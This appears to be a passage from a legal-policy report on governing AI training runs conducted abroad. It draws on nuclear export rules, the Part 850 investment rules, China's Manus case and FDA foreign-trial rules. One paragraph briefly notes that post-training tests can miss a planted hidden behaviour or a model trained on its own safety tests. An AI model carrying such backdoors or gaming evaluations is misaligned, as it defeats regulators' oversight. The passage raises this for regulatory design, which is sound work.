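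Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations controls nuclear know-how. Anyone under US jurisdiction needs authorization to help produce special nuclear material abroad, and so do the subsidiaries, contractors and licensees they control. A general authorization covers many friendly countries, and companies working there only have to report what they are doing. Work in other countries needs specific approval from the Secretary of Energy. The best-known prosecution was of Allen Ho, an American engineer who recruited US experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without authorization.

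A training-stage rule could copy these two levels by requiring notice for a run in a country with an inspection agreement and approval for a run anywhere else. Moving a run abroad could then change how heavy the duty is, but would not end it.

### Compute thresholds in the investment rules

The Treasury's outbound investment rules, Part 850, are the closest precedent in one respect, because they combine a duty on nationals with a compute threshold. Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) explains that since January 2025 they have applied to US citizens and permanent residents "wherever located" and to American companies, including their foreign branches. An investor must notify the Treasury before or soon after investing in a Chinese company that develops a model with more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ for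 a model trained mainly on biological sequences, the investment is illegal. The rules also cover models for some military and surveillance uses, whatever their size.

The lower threshold is now very low. With H100s at 40% utilization, 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for three days.

Part 850 rested on emergency powers until December 2025, when Congress passed the COINS Act. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the act gave the program its own statutory basis. The U.S. Treasury must issue new regulations by March 13, 2027. Its proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), was open for comment until December 7, 2026. The Treasury's history of the program mentions notifications, guidance and monitoring, but no penalties.

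The proposal would drop the compute thresholds and ban covered investments in any company from the listed countries that develops an AI system of any kind. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reason, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can now distinguish advanced models. That is a serious concern for training-stage rules too, but the Treasury can do without thresholds because it wants to stop nearly all such investment anyway. A safety regulator would still need a compute threshold as a first filter, because without one it would receive notices even for student projects.

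The investment rules also cover foreign subsidiaries by placing a duty on the American parent. According to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the proposal keeps the parent's duty to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent banned transactions by foreign entities it controls. Violators could be fined up to twice the value of the transaction, and the Treasury could order them to sell the investment. The proposal would remove criminal penalties from the regulations.

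### A German law that reached too far

Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 shows the problems a law can cause when it is unclear how it applies abroad. The act allowed research only with embryonic stem cells that already existed on January 1, 2002, and made unapproved import or use a crime. German criminal law can also punish someone who assists from Germany in an act committed abroad, even if the act is legal there. Researchers feared that advising a laboratory in Britain or Israel that used cells created after that date could make them accomplices. Those at public universities also worried because German law covers some offenses that officials commit abroad in connection with their work.

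In 2006 the German Research Foundation called for removing the threat of punishment. In 2008 Parliament moved the cutoff date to May 1, 2007, and limited the Act's rules on use to cells located in Germany. After that, a German scientist could work with newer cells in a foreign laboratory without breaking the Act.

Parliament thus accepted a gap in the law's coverage abroad to protect international cooperation. A legislature concerned about training runs will probably choose to close that gap, but it can avoid the German problem by specifying who owes the duty. For example, a professor who advises a foreign developer for an afternoon shouldn't have to report its training run.

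### China and the emigration of Manus

China has gone furthest in trying to keep technology and staff under its control after a company moves. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* traces Manus, which makes AI agents, to a Beijing company established in April 2022. Manus left China in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes how the founders dissolved the original Chinese entity, moved the core team to Singapore and set up a Cayman and Singapore holding structure. Meta then bought the company for about $2 billion.

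On April 27, 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus, which had already closed, and ordered the parties to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long, gave no reasons and referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity. China's controls on exporting technology and data could have led to an investigation, but O'Melveny says they gave the government no power to reverse a change of ownership, so it used its foreign investment review.

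Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains the likely reasoning as substance over form. Manus had developed its core technology in China, its founders and engineers came from there, and its data had links to the country. Applying jurisdiction on this basis goes well beyond the ordinary nationality principle, since on paper one foreign company had bought another.

The parties probably obeyed more because of other pressures than because of the wording of the review measures, which contain no specific penalty for failing to file, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. Authorities had reportedly barred two co-founders from leaving China during the investigation, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought Manus back for $2 billion, and it resumed independent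 operation on September 1, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

China reversed the sale of Manus but not the company's move to Singapore. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) still describes Manus as based in Singapore, where its two co-founders appeared at a product launch in September. By then, the company had begun building products for the Chinese market.

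Beijing has since tightened the rules on staff and know-how. Under investment provisions in force since July 2026, companies may not transfer restricted technology abroad by sending technical staff, giving guidance or arranging training (Washinmura, *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment*, 2026). If a developer's training code counted as restricted technology, a trip like the one in the hard-drive case might now need permission. Since September 15, the government can also bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export or technology rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), a person's job or employer alone isn't sufficient grounds for a ban, and the person must receive written notice of the facts. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that tracks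 trade rules, had found no reported use of this power by November 6.

A separate, less formal system of travel approvals affects more people. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carries a Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by September the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of some executives. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

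These methods would be wrong in a safety rule. People have a right to leave their own country, and children should not need permission to travel because a parent trains models. The methods may also not work for long, because engineers who want an international career have a reason to emigrate before they become important enough to restrict. The useful lesson from Manus is that a company that moves abroad usually leaves behind people, property or customers, and a government can enforce ordinary fines against those.

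### A duty that follows the developer

A national legislature could write the duty along these lines, with the threshold and notice period as examples:

1. **Company.** The law covers any company that is organized here or has its principal place of business here, and that plans a training run whose stages will together exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. **Duty.** The company must notify the regulator 30 days before the run begins and meet the published security standard throughout, wherever the computation takes place and whoever operates the machines.
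3. **Controlled entities.** The company must ensure that every entity it controls does the same. Control means holding most of the votes, appointing most of the board, or being able to decide what the entity trains.
4. **Runs by others.** An outside party's run counts as the company's own if the company directs it, or if the company contributes money, staff, code or weights and gains a right to use the resulting model.
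5. **Evidence.** The company must keep records at home of where each stage ran, on which chips and for how long. It may rent only from operators that agree to show their logs to the regulator.
6. **Conflicting law.** If the host country's law forbids compliance, the company must say so before the run and agree on a substitute with the regulator.

Clause 3 closes the gap that BIS's September 2024 reporting proposal left for foreign subsidiaries by making the parent responsible, as the investment rules do. The clause's "ensure" is stricter than the investment rules' "all reasonable steps". That seems fair for training runs, because a parent that can replace a subsidiary's board can also stop it from renting 64,000 chips.

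Joint ventures are harder to cover. If an American developer and a Malaysian company each own half, neither has a majority, and clause 3 may not apply. Clause 4 applies if the American partner supplies its training code and has the right to use the finished model. A passive investor with a 30% stake and no right to the model would have no obligations, and it couldn't make the venture comply anyway. The Treasury's proposal covers the act of entering a joint venture, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). A training-stage rule could add a similar safeguard by forbidding developers from joining a venture that plans covered runs unless the founding agreement requires compliance.

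Clause 4 also needs a provision that lets one notice cover all the companies that share a training run. Otherwise, a cloud company that invests in a developer and may use its models would have to file a second notice of the same run.

Suppose the developer licenses its code to an independent Norwegian firm, which trains a model, owns it and pays royalties. The American company doesn't direct the run and can't use the result, so the duty doesn't apply. The company could evade the duty by arranging in advance to buy the model a year later, so the regulator should be able to treat such an option, written or not, as a right to use the model. But if the Norwegian firm really is independent, the license is a transfer of technology, which the home country could stop only with export controls on code or weights. BIS repealed its control on weights in November 2026, and export controls can't recall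 code that a company has already published.

A company can escape rules based on its nationality if its founders emigrate. Clause 1 still applies to a company that reincorporates in Singapore but leaves its management in San Francisco, because its principal place of business is still in San Francisco. The clause no longer applies if everyone leaves. The legislature could bind American citizens individually, as § 744.6 does, but many AI researchers aren't citizens, and those who are can renounce their citizenship. A better addition would be a requirement to give notice and meet the security standard before moving a covered model's weights out of the country.

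Few companies would move abroad to avoid a light rule. If moving delayed a developer's next model by 90 days, the delay alone would cost $2.4 billion, at $27 million a day. Only something like a ban on large training runs could make the move worthwhile.

This kind of rule has failed before because it conflicted with the host country's law. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments objected, and France ordered Dresser's French subsidiary to deliver its compressors. The US government penalized the subsidiary, then lifted the controls within five months. A duty to give notice and protect weights should provoke much less resistance, since it wouldn't require a French company to break a contract with a third country. According to a Caixin headline, Singapore said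 the Manus affair had broken none of its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

Some real conflicts will remain. For example, a host country's secrecy law may bar an operator from showing its logs to a foreign agency. The developer chose the host, so it should have to check for such laws before signing the lease. Clause 6 would excuse the developer only if it had told the regulator in time to agree on an alternative, such as an inspection by the host's own officials. The developer would have a fairer excuse if the host passed a new secrecy law halfway through a run.

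### Evidence a home regulator could compel

A frontier training run abroad leaves a lot of evidence at the developer's head office. Renting the compute for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $1 billion, and a payment of that size appears in the parent company's accounts even if a subsidiary signs the lease. The regulator could demand the contract, board papers, compute budgets, code repositories and records of remote logins by engineers in the home country. It could also question those engineers under oath and protect anyone who reports a hidden run.

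American courts can usually order a company to produce documents it controls, including those of a foreign subsidiary. They can also subpoena US citizens abroad under a successor to the law used against Blackmer. A foreign blocking statute doesn't automatically excuse a company from producing documents, although courts weigh the foreign government's interest.

The regulator can't normally compel the foreign operator or its foreign staff, so clause 5 makes access to logs a condition of the lease. If the operator later refuses access, the regulator can't seize its servers, but it can penalize the developer and treat the missing logs as grounds for suspicion. At $27 million a day, avoiding 60 days of delay is worth $1.6 billion to the developer, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. A fine set as a share of worldwide revenue, or an order to stop using the model at home, might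 be enough to deter it.

### Why a US state can do less

California could adopt the same clauses, but it would have a weaker legal basis for them. States have some power over their citizens outside their borders. In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), the Supreme Court let Florida punish a resident for using banned diving equipment to collect sponges, even if he did so beyond the state's waters. The state had a legitimate interest, and its law didn't conflict with an act of Congress.

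However, foreign affairs are mostly a federal matter. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe, because it interfered with the president's diplomacy. A state law requiring companies to report a subsidiary's training run in Abu Dhabi could face the same objection if the federal government were negotiating with the United Arab Emirates over chips. The Constitution also limits how far a state can regulate commerce beyond its borders, though the Court narrowed that limit in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

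A state like California has a stronger legal position if it requires records and notices from a company's San Francisco office and doesn't try to regulate foreign operators. It still can't stop the developer from moving its headquarters to Texas, which is the easiest way to leave because no one needs a visa.

### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, the home country can put duties on both the developer and the operator and compare their records. This is the strongest position a regulator can have over a run abroad.

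In Case B, the duty still covers the developer, even when it uses a controlled subsidiary. Access to the operator's logs depends on the lease or on help from the host country. The duty does not cover a truly independent licensee or a developer that has emigrated completely.

In Case C, the developer isn't a national of the regulating country, so it has no obligations under this rule. The country could only restrict its own citizens who work for the developer, or cover runs that the developer directs from an office on the country's territory. Neither option would usually help with a Chinese company whose engineers in Beijing train on chips in Malaysia.

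## Refusing products developed under lower standards: the example of foreign clinical trials

A duty on a country's own developers doesn't bind a foreign company that trains in a third country, but the regulating country can refuse to let that company sell its model there. Medicines regulators have decades of experience with this approach. A drug company may test a new medicine almost anywhere, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the results only if the trial met certain standards. Without acceptable results, the company can't sell the drug to Americans.

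### Why drug trials moved abroad

Companies usually test a drug in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 repeats the test in a larger group of patients. The company responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, often runs it at hospitals in several countries.

*Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, gives several reasons why sponsors run trials abroad. Trials cost less in many countries, a larger pool of patients lets sponsors finish sooner, and some governments want local trials before they approve a drug.

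Regulatory delay is another reason sponsors run trials abroad. A sponsor testing a new drug in the United States must file an investigational new drug application (IND) and wait 30 days while the FDA reviews the plan. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notification to the regulator. A physician argues in BioSpace's *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs* that extra procedures at home push the first patients into studies overseas. Staff losses at the FDA in 2025 may have made this worse. A consultant quoted in Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026) says the agency's guidance has become more cautious and that companies are turning to European, Japanese and Canadian regulators for advice.

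A sponsor doesn't need an investigational new drug application for a trial that takes place entirely outside the United States. The requirement comes from a ban on shipping unapproved drugs in interstate commerce, and that ban doesn't extend to foreign countries. Sponsors can therefore lawfully avoid the requirement by moving the trial abroad, much as a developer could avoid a training-stage rule that applied only to domestic data centers. The inspector general found in 2007 that the FDA often didn't know about a foreign trial until the results arrived.

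The 2010 report examined trials behind the drugs and biologics (such as vaccines) that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008.

| | United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Trial sites | 5,459 | 6,485 |
| People enrolled | 67,169 | 232,532 |
| Sites where the FDA inspected the investigator | 102 (1.9%) | 45 (0.7%) |

Of the 121 applications with enough information to classify, 80% contained foreign data and ten contained only foreign data. The foreign share of enrollment was 78%, but that figure is a little misleading because a single Swedish trial had almost 83,000 participants. Without that trial, the share falls to 69%.

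Most of these sponsors probably didn't go abroad mainly for lighter oversight, since 60% of the foreign sites were in Western Europe. Central and South America had 7% of the foreign sites but 26% of the people enrolled abroad. Peru alone had 13,628 participants, and the FDA inspected no trial there for these approvals.

Since then, the largest shift has been to China. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* cites a study that found China had fewer than 8% of the world's clinical trials in 2010 and had overtaken the United States in annual registrations by 2020. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas* reports that the number of drug-development programs worldwide rose from 10,417 in 2015 to 18,999 in 2024. Neither figure can be compared directly with the inspector general's, because many Chinese trials are never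 used to support an American application.

### The conditions for accepting foreign results

The main American rule is 21 CFR 312.120, which covers foreign trials run without an IND. According to LegalFix's *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND*, a reprint of the rule, the FDA accepts a well-designed and well-conducted study if it followed good clinical practice, a standard for how researchers carry out, record and report a trial. An independent ethics committee must approve the study before it begins and keep reviewing it, and participants must freely give informed consent. The FDA must also be able to inspect the site to check the data if it considers this necessary. The sponsor must submit supporting records, including the investigators' qualifications and a detailed summary of the protocol, so the FDA receives much of what an IND would have contained, but after the trial.

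Until 2008, the rule required foreign studies to follow either the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles for medical research, or local law, whichever protected participants more (Federal Register, 2008). The FDA replaced this with a requirement to follow good clinical practice. Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reports complaints from health advocates that the change weakened ethical protection.

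Another rule, 21 CFR 314.106, applies when a company seeks approval based on foreign data alone. The data must apply to American patients and medical practice, and the investigators must have recognized competence. The FDA must either consider the data valid without an inspection or be able to validate them through an inspection or other appropriate means.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014) requires trials outside the Union to follow principles "equivalent" to its own on participants' rights and safety and on the reliability of the data. EU medicines law applies a similar test when a company wants to sell a drug. Under the regulation, a sponsor applying to run a trial in the EU can cite another recent trial only if it entered that trial in a public register before the trial began. A sponsor that might want to use its results in Europe therefore has to register the trial before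 enrolling anyone, even if the trial takes place entirely in India.

### When regulators refused

In 2022 the FDA refused sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that Eli Lilly had licensed from the Chinese company Innovent. The main trial enrolled 397 patients, all in China, and compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone. American doctors were already commonly giving a similar drug, pembrolizumab, with chemotherapy, so the trial didn't show whether sintilimab was as good as the treatment Americans already had. The FDA based its refusal on the trial's limited relevance to American patients, not on fraud. Its advisers had voted 14 to 1 to require a further trial, and the agency recommended one in several countries.

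The FDA raised a similar objection in November 2026, when it refused ivonescimab, another Chinese lung cancer drug, licensed by Summit Therapeutics. BioSpace's *Summit's rejection letter reveals FDA's deeper concerns about trial design, safety* reports that the main result measured how long patients lived without their cancer worsening, and that 93% of the events behind it occurred in patients enrolled in China. The FDA had warned the company about this in March 2023 and May 2025. The drug had other weaknesses, including the lack of a statistically significant improvement in survival, according to Robbins's *US FDA rejects closely watched lung cancer drug from China*.

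The FDA has also accepted Chinese evidence, approving the cancer drug penpulimab in April 2025 with support from a Phase 2 trial conducted only in China. FDA staff had inspected three of the trial's investigators there, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026).

European regulators have dealt with falsified data on a larger scale. In 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, which tested generic drugs for other companies. They found that staff had manipulated participants' heart tracings, apparently for at least five years. The European Medicines Agency then reviewed more than 1,000 drugs that relied on the company's studies, counting each strength and form separately. It found enough other evidence for about 300 and recommended suspending around 700. The agency had no evidence that any of these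 drugs was harmful or ineffective, but it could no longer trust the studies. India objected and postponed trade talks with the EU.

Something similar happened with Synapse Labs, a testing company in Pune, after Spanish inspectors found irregular data and poor documentation. In December 2023 the European agency recommended suspending most of the more than 400 generic drugs involved, because only 35 had adequate supporting data from other sources. National authorities could delay a suspension for up to two years if a drug was critical for their patients, which shows how hard it is for regulators to withdraw a product that people already depend on.

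### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the FDA announced a review of new trials that sent Americans' living cells to China and other countries for genetic engineering. In August 2026, after three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, members of Congress asked the agency to stop using Chinese trial data unless it had inspected the site within the past 12 months, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *FDA* (2026). Such a requirement would take many more staff. If the FDA had been required to inspect every foreign site in the inspector general's sample, it would have had to make 6,485 visits instead of 45.

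Senior FDA officials responded on September 2 with a statement announcing more inspectors for foreign trials and more inspections of Phase 1 studies. The agency will also publish more about sites that deny access or attach conditions to it. Goodwin mentions demands that inspectors endorse political principles unrelated to their work. The officials told sponsors to treat a lack of access as "a material factor in their regulatory strategy". If the FDA can't check the data, it may refuse them, even when the host government keeps inspectors out.

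Congress is still pressing for more restrictions. In July, a House committee began investigating American companies' trials at Chinese military hospitals and in Xinjiang (Serebrov, 2026, *Some clinical trials in China under US congressional scrutiny*). National Law Review's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy* describes language in a House report, not yet enacted by Congress, that would limit the FDA's use of data from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in investigational new drug applications.

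The government is also trying to draw early trials back to the United States. *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026) describes a set of reforms from June, called Operation TrialBlazer, that aims to cut six to 12 months from the time it takes to start testing a drug in people. The FDA has separately proposed halving its application fee, a saving of about $2.3 million, for drugs with a Phase 1 trial based in the United States. The time saved is probably worth far more to sponsors than the discount. A government worried about offshore AI training could likewise speed up its own approvals before it threatens to exclude any products.

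### What the conditions achieved

Access to the American and European markets has given sponsors a strong reason to follow a common written standard. The inspector general says some countries modeled their own trial laws on the international guideline for good clinical practice. Sponsors that ignore the conditions can lose years of work, as Lilly did with sintilimab.

Checking has been much weaker. In 2010 FDA reviewers relied mainly on sponsors' assurances that they had followed good clinical practice. The agency inspected 45 foreign sites for 97 applications with foreign data. It chose sites partly by how many people they had enrolled, so its inspections covered a larger share of the important evidence than of the sites (0.7%). Still, GVK's staff manipulated records for years before inspectors noticed, and the FDA mentioned audits in its 2026 statement that found invented participants,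 false laboratory results and concealed side effects.

The conditions protect trial participants least. In 1996 Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children in Kano, Nigeria, during a meningitis epidemic. Eleven of about 200 children died, in nearly equal numbers on Pfizer's drug and on the standard treatment, so the deaths alone don't show that the drug was to blame. But families said nobody had properly asked for their consent. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and agreed in 2009 to a $75 million settlement with Kano State. Refusing the trial's results couldn't have helped those children. Wolfe (2010) argued more broadly, in *Foreign Clinical Trials for U.S. Drugs Present Significant Threat to Test Subjects*, that people in many countries have weaker protection than Americans. Inspection counts don't measure how often foreign participants are harmed, and a sponsor that abandons a drug after a bad trial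 may never submit the results to the FDA.

### An equivalent rule for AI models

A legislature could apply the same approach to training. The EU already attaches duties to placing a model on its market, but the rule sketched here would also make market entry depend on how the developer conducted the training run. Its threshold and time limits are examples.

1. **Market condition.** Nobody may offer a model here, by download or online, if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the provider has submitted a training file and the regulator has had 30 days to object.
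2. **Registration.** The developer must have registered the run with the regulator before it began.
3. **Training file.** The file states where each stage ran, on which chips and for how long, who operated the machines, who had access to the weights, how the developer protected them, which tests it performed during the run, and what went wrong.
4. **Audit.** The regulator or an approved auditor may question staff, examine the logs and visit the data center. If the operator or the host country refuses access, the regulator may treat whatever it couldn't check as unproven.
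5. **Derived models.** The same duties apply to a model that a developer built from a covered model's weights or trained mainly on its output.
6. **Unreliable operators.** If an operator falsified records for one developer, every provider whose model trained there must support its file with other evidence.

Clause 2, which borrows from the EU's trial register, is the most important. It gives any developer that might want to sell in the country a reason to contact the regulator before training. Without it, a developer could train for three months in an unprotected data center and assemble its paperwork afterwards. Some developers won't have planned to enter that market when they trained, so the regulator needs a slower route for unregistered runs, perhaps with a longer audit.

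Clause 4 puts the burden of proof on the developer, so poor records would hurt the developer, whereas in the Getty case they hurt the other side. Clause 6 is modeled on what happened to the drugs tested at GVK and Synapse. It would give foreign operators outside the regulator's authority a commercial reason to keep accurate logs, because developers would avoid a data center whose records could get them shut out of a market.

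The file should concentrate on what nobody can discover from the finished model. A foreign trial is often the main evidence that a drug works, but an AI regulator depends less on foreign tests because it can run its own on the finished model. However, those tests won't show whether someone copied the weights during training. They may also miss a hidden behavior that an attacker planted through the training data, or the fact that the developer trained the model on the safety tests it later passed.

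Large training runs should be easier to inspect than drug trials because they use far fewer sites. If 40 models a year crossed the threshold and each had trained at two data centers, auditors could visit every data center with 80 inspections. The FDA carried out 147 inspections for the trials behind one year's drug approvals and covered only 1.2% of the sites.

Trade law doesn't necessarily forbid such a rule. The United States banned shrimp from countries whose boats didn't use nets that let sea turtles escape. The World Trade Organization's appeals body objected in 1998 to how the United States applied the ban, then in 2001 accepted a revised version that let exporters use other, comparably effective methods. A rule for AI would have a better chance if it accepted equivalent foreign standards and imposed the same conditions on models trained at home. However, online access to a model may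 count as a service, and different trade rules apply to services.

### Which markets are large enough

A developer will comply if access to the market is worth more than compliance costs. The earlier calculations assumed a model that earns $10 billion a year in profit worldwide. Suppose it sells for one year before a newer model replaces it, and a share s of the profit comes from the regulating country. The developer complies when

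s × $10 billion > cost of compliance

If registration, security and the audit cost $50 million, complying is worthwhile for the developer in any market that provides more than 0.5% of the model's profit. If compliance also delays the model everywhere by 60 days, it costs another $1.6 billion, and the market would have to provide about 17% of the profit. A country that provides 3% could demand good records, but it would probably lose the model if it demanded a two-month pause in training.

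Short of leaving the market, the developer can also keep selling an older model in that country or release the new one there later. Meta decided in 2024 to withhold some of its multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Small countries could counter these tactics by adopting one standard and accepting one another's audits, much as EU members share a medicines agency.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

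A drug company normally earns nothing from an unapproved drug, apart from what investors or a licensing partner will pay for its prospects. An AI developer can keep using a model internally after a regulator refuses it, in the ways Kwon and Casper describe. A condition on market access therefore puts less pressure on a developer whose model is most valuable in-house, and those may be the models that worry a safety regulator most.

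Refusal also does nothing about a thief who already has the weights. If the developer publishes them, people in the regulating country can download them from abroad. The government could still stop domestic cloud companies from hosting the model and large businesses from using it, which would limit commercial use but would not stop determined individuals. Smuggled drugs pose a similar problem, but smugglers have to ship each new batch of pills, whereas anyone with one copy of a model can make more.

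A failed drug application is often easier to repair than a breach of training-stage rules. The FDA could tell Lilly to run another trial of sintilimab because the drug itself hadn't changed. If a developer left its weights poorly guarded for 90 days, no later test could prove that nobody had copied them. The developer could train a new model under better conditions for perhaps $1 billion, but the first set of weights would still exist. In practice the regulator would have to choose between fining the developer and excluding the model, and once customers were asking for the model, the regulator would be tempted to choose the fine. The EU's delays for critical drugs show how this happens. A published scale of penalties, with exclusion reserved for unregistered runs and falsified records, would be more believable than a threat to exclude every violator.

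Training records are easier to keep than drug trial records, but they may be harder to verify. A large drug trial produces files at hundreds of hospitals, some of them on paper, while a computing cluster logs most of its activity automatically. Inspectors of drug trials can compare a sponsor's data with hospital records and can sometimes check that a participant exists. An AI developer, however, may control nearly all the logs of a training run and could rewrite them in one place. The main outside evidence is the data center operator's billing data and electricity use, which are not independent if the developer owns the data center.

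Developers could make their logs much harder to falsify later by sending the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's logs during the run. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. At 32 bytes a day, the hashes for a 90-day run would total less than 3 kilobytes, and the regulator would learn nothing about the logs' contents until an audit. Hashes wouldn't reveal false information recorded from the start, so auditors would still have to compare the logs with the operator's bills and question staff.

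### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, a market condition applies if the domestic developer sells at home, as most large developers do. The regulator can already order both companies to hand over records, so the condition mainly adds the threat of exclusion from the market.

The condition is more useful in Case B, because the developer has to obtain the foreign operator's logs and arrange access to its site. The developer can't avoid the condition by using a foreign subsidiary, since it applies to the model regardless of which company signed the lease. The developer could still avoid it by keeping the model for internal use or selling it only in other countries.

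In Case C, the condition applies to a foreign developer that wants customers in the regulating country. For example, a French company that trained in Norway would have to submit a training file before selling in the United States. The EU or Brazil could also use the condition, because it doesn't depend on controlling chips. The condition would not apply to a Chinese developer that trains in Malaysia and sells only in China.
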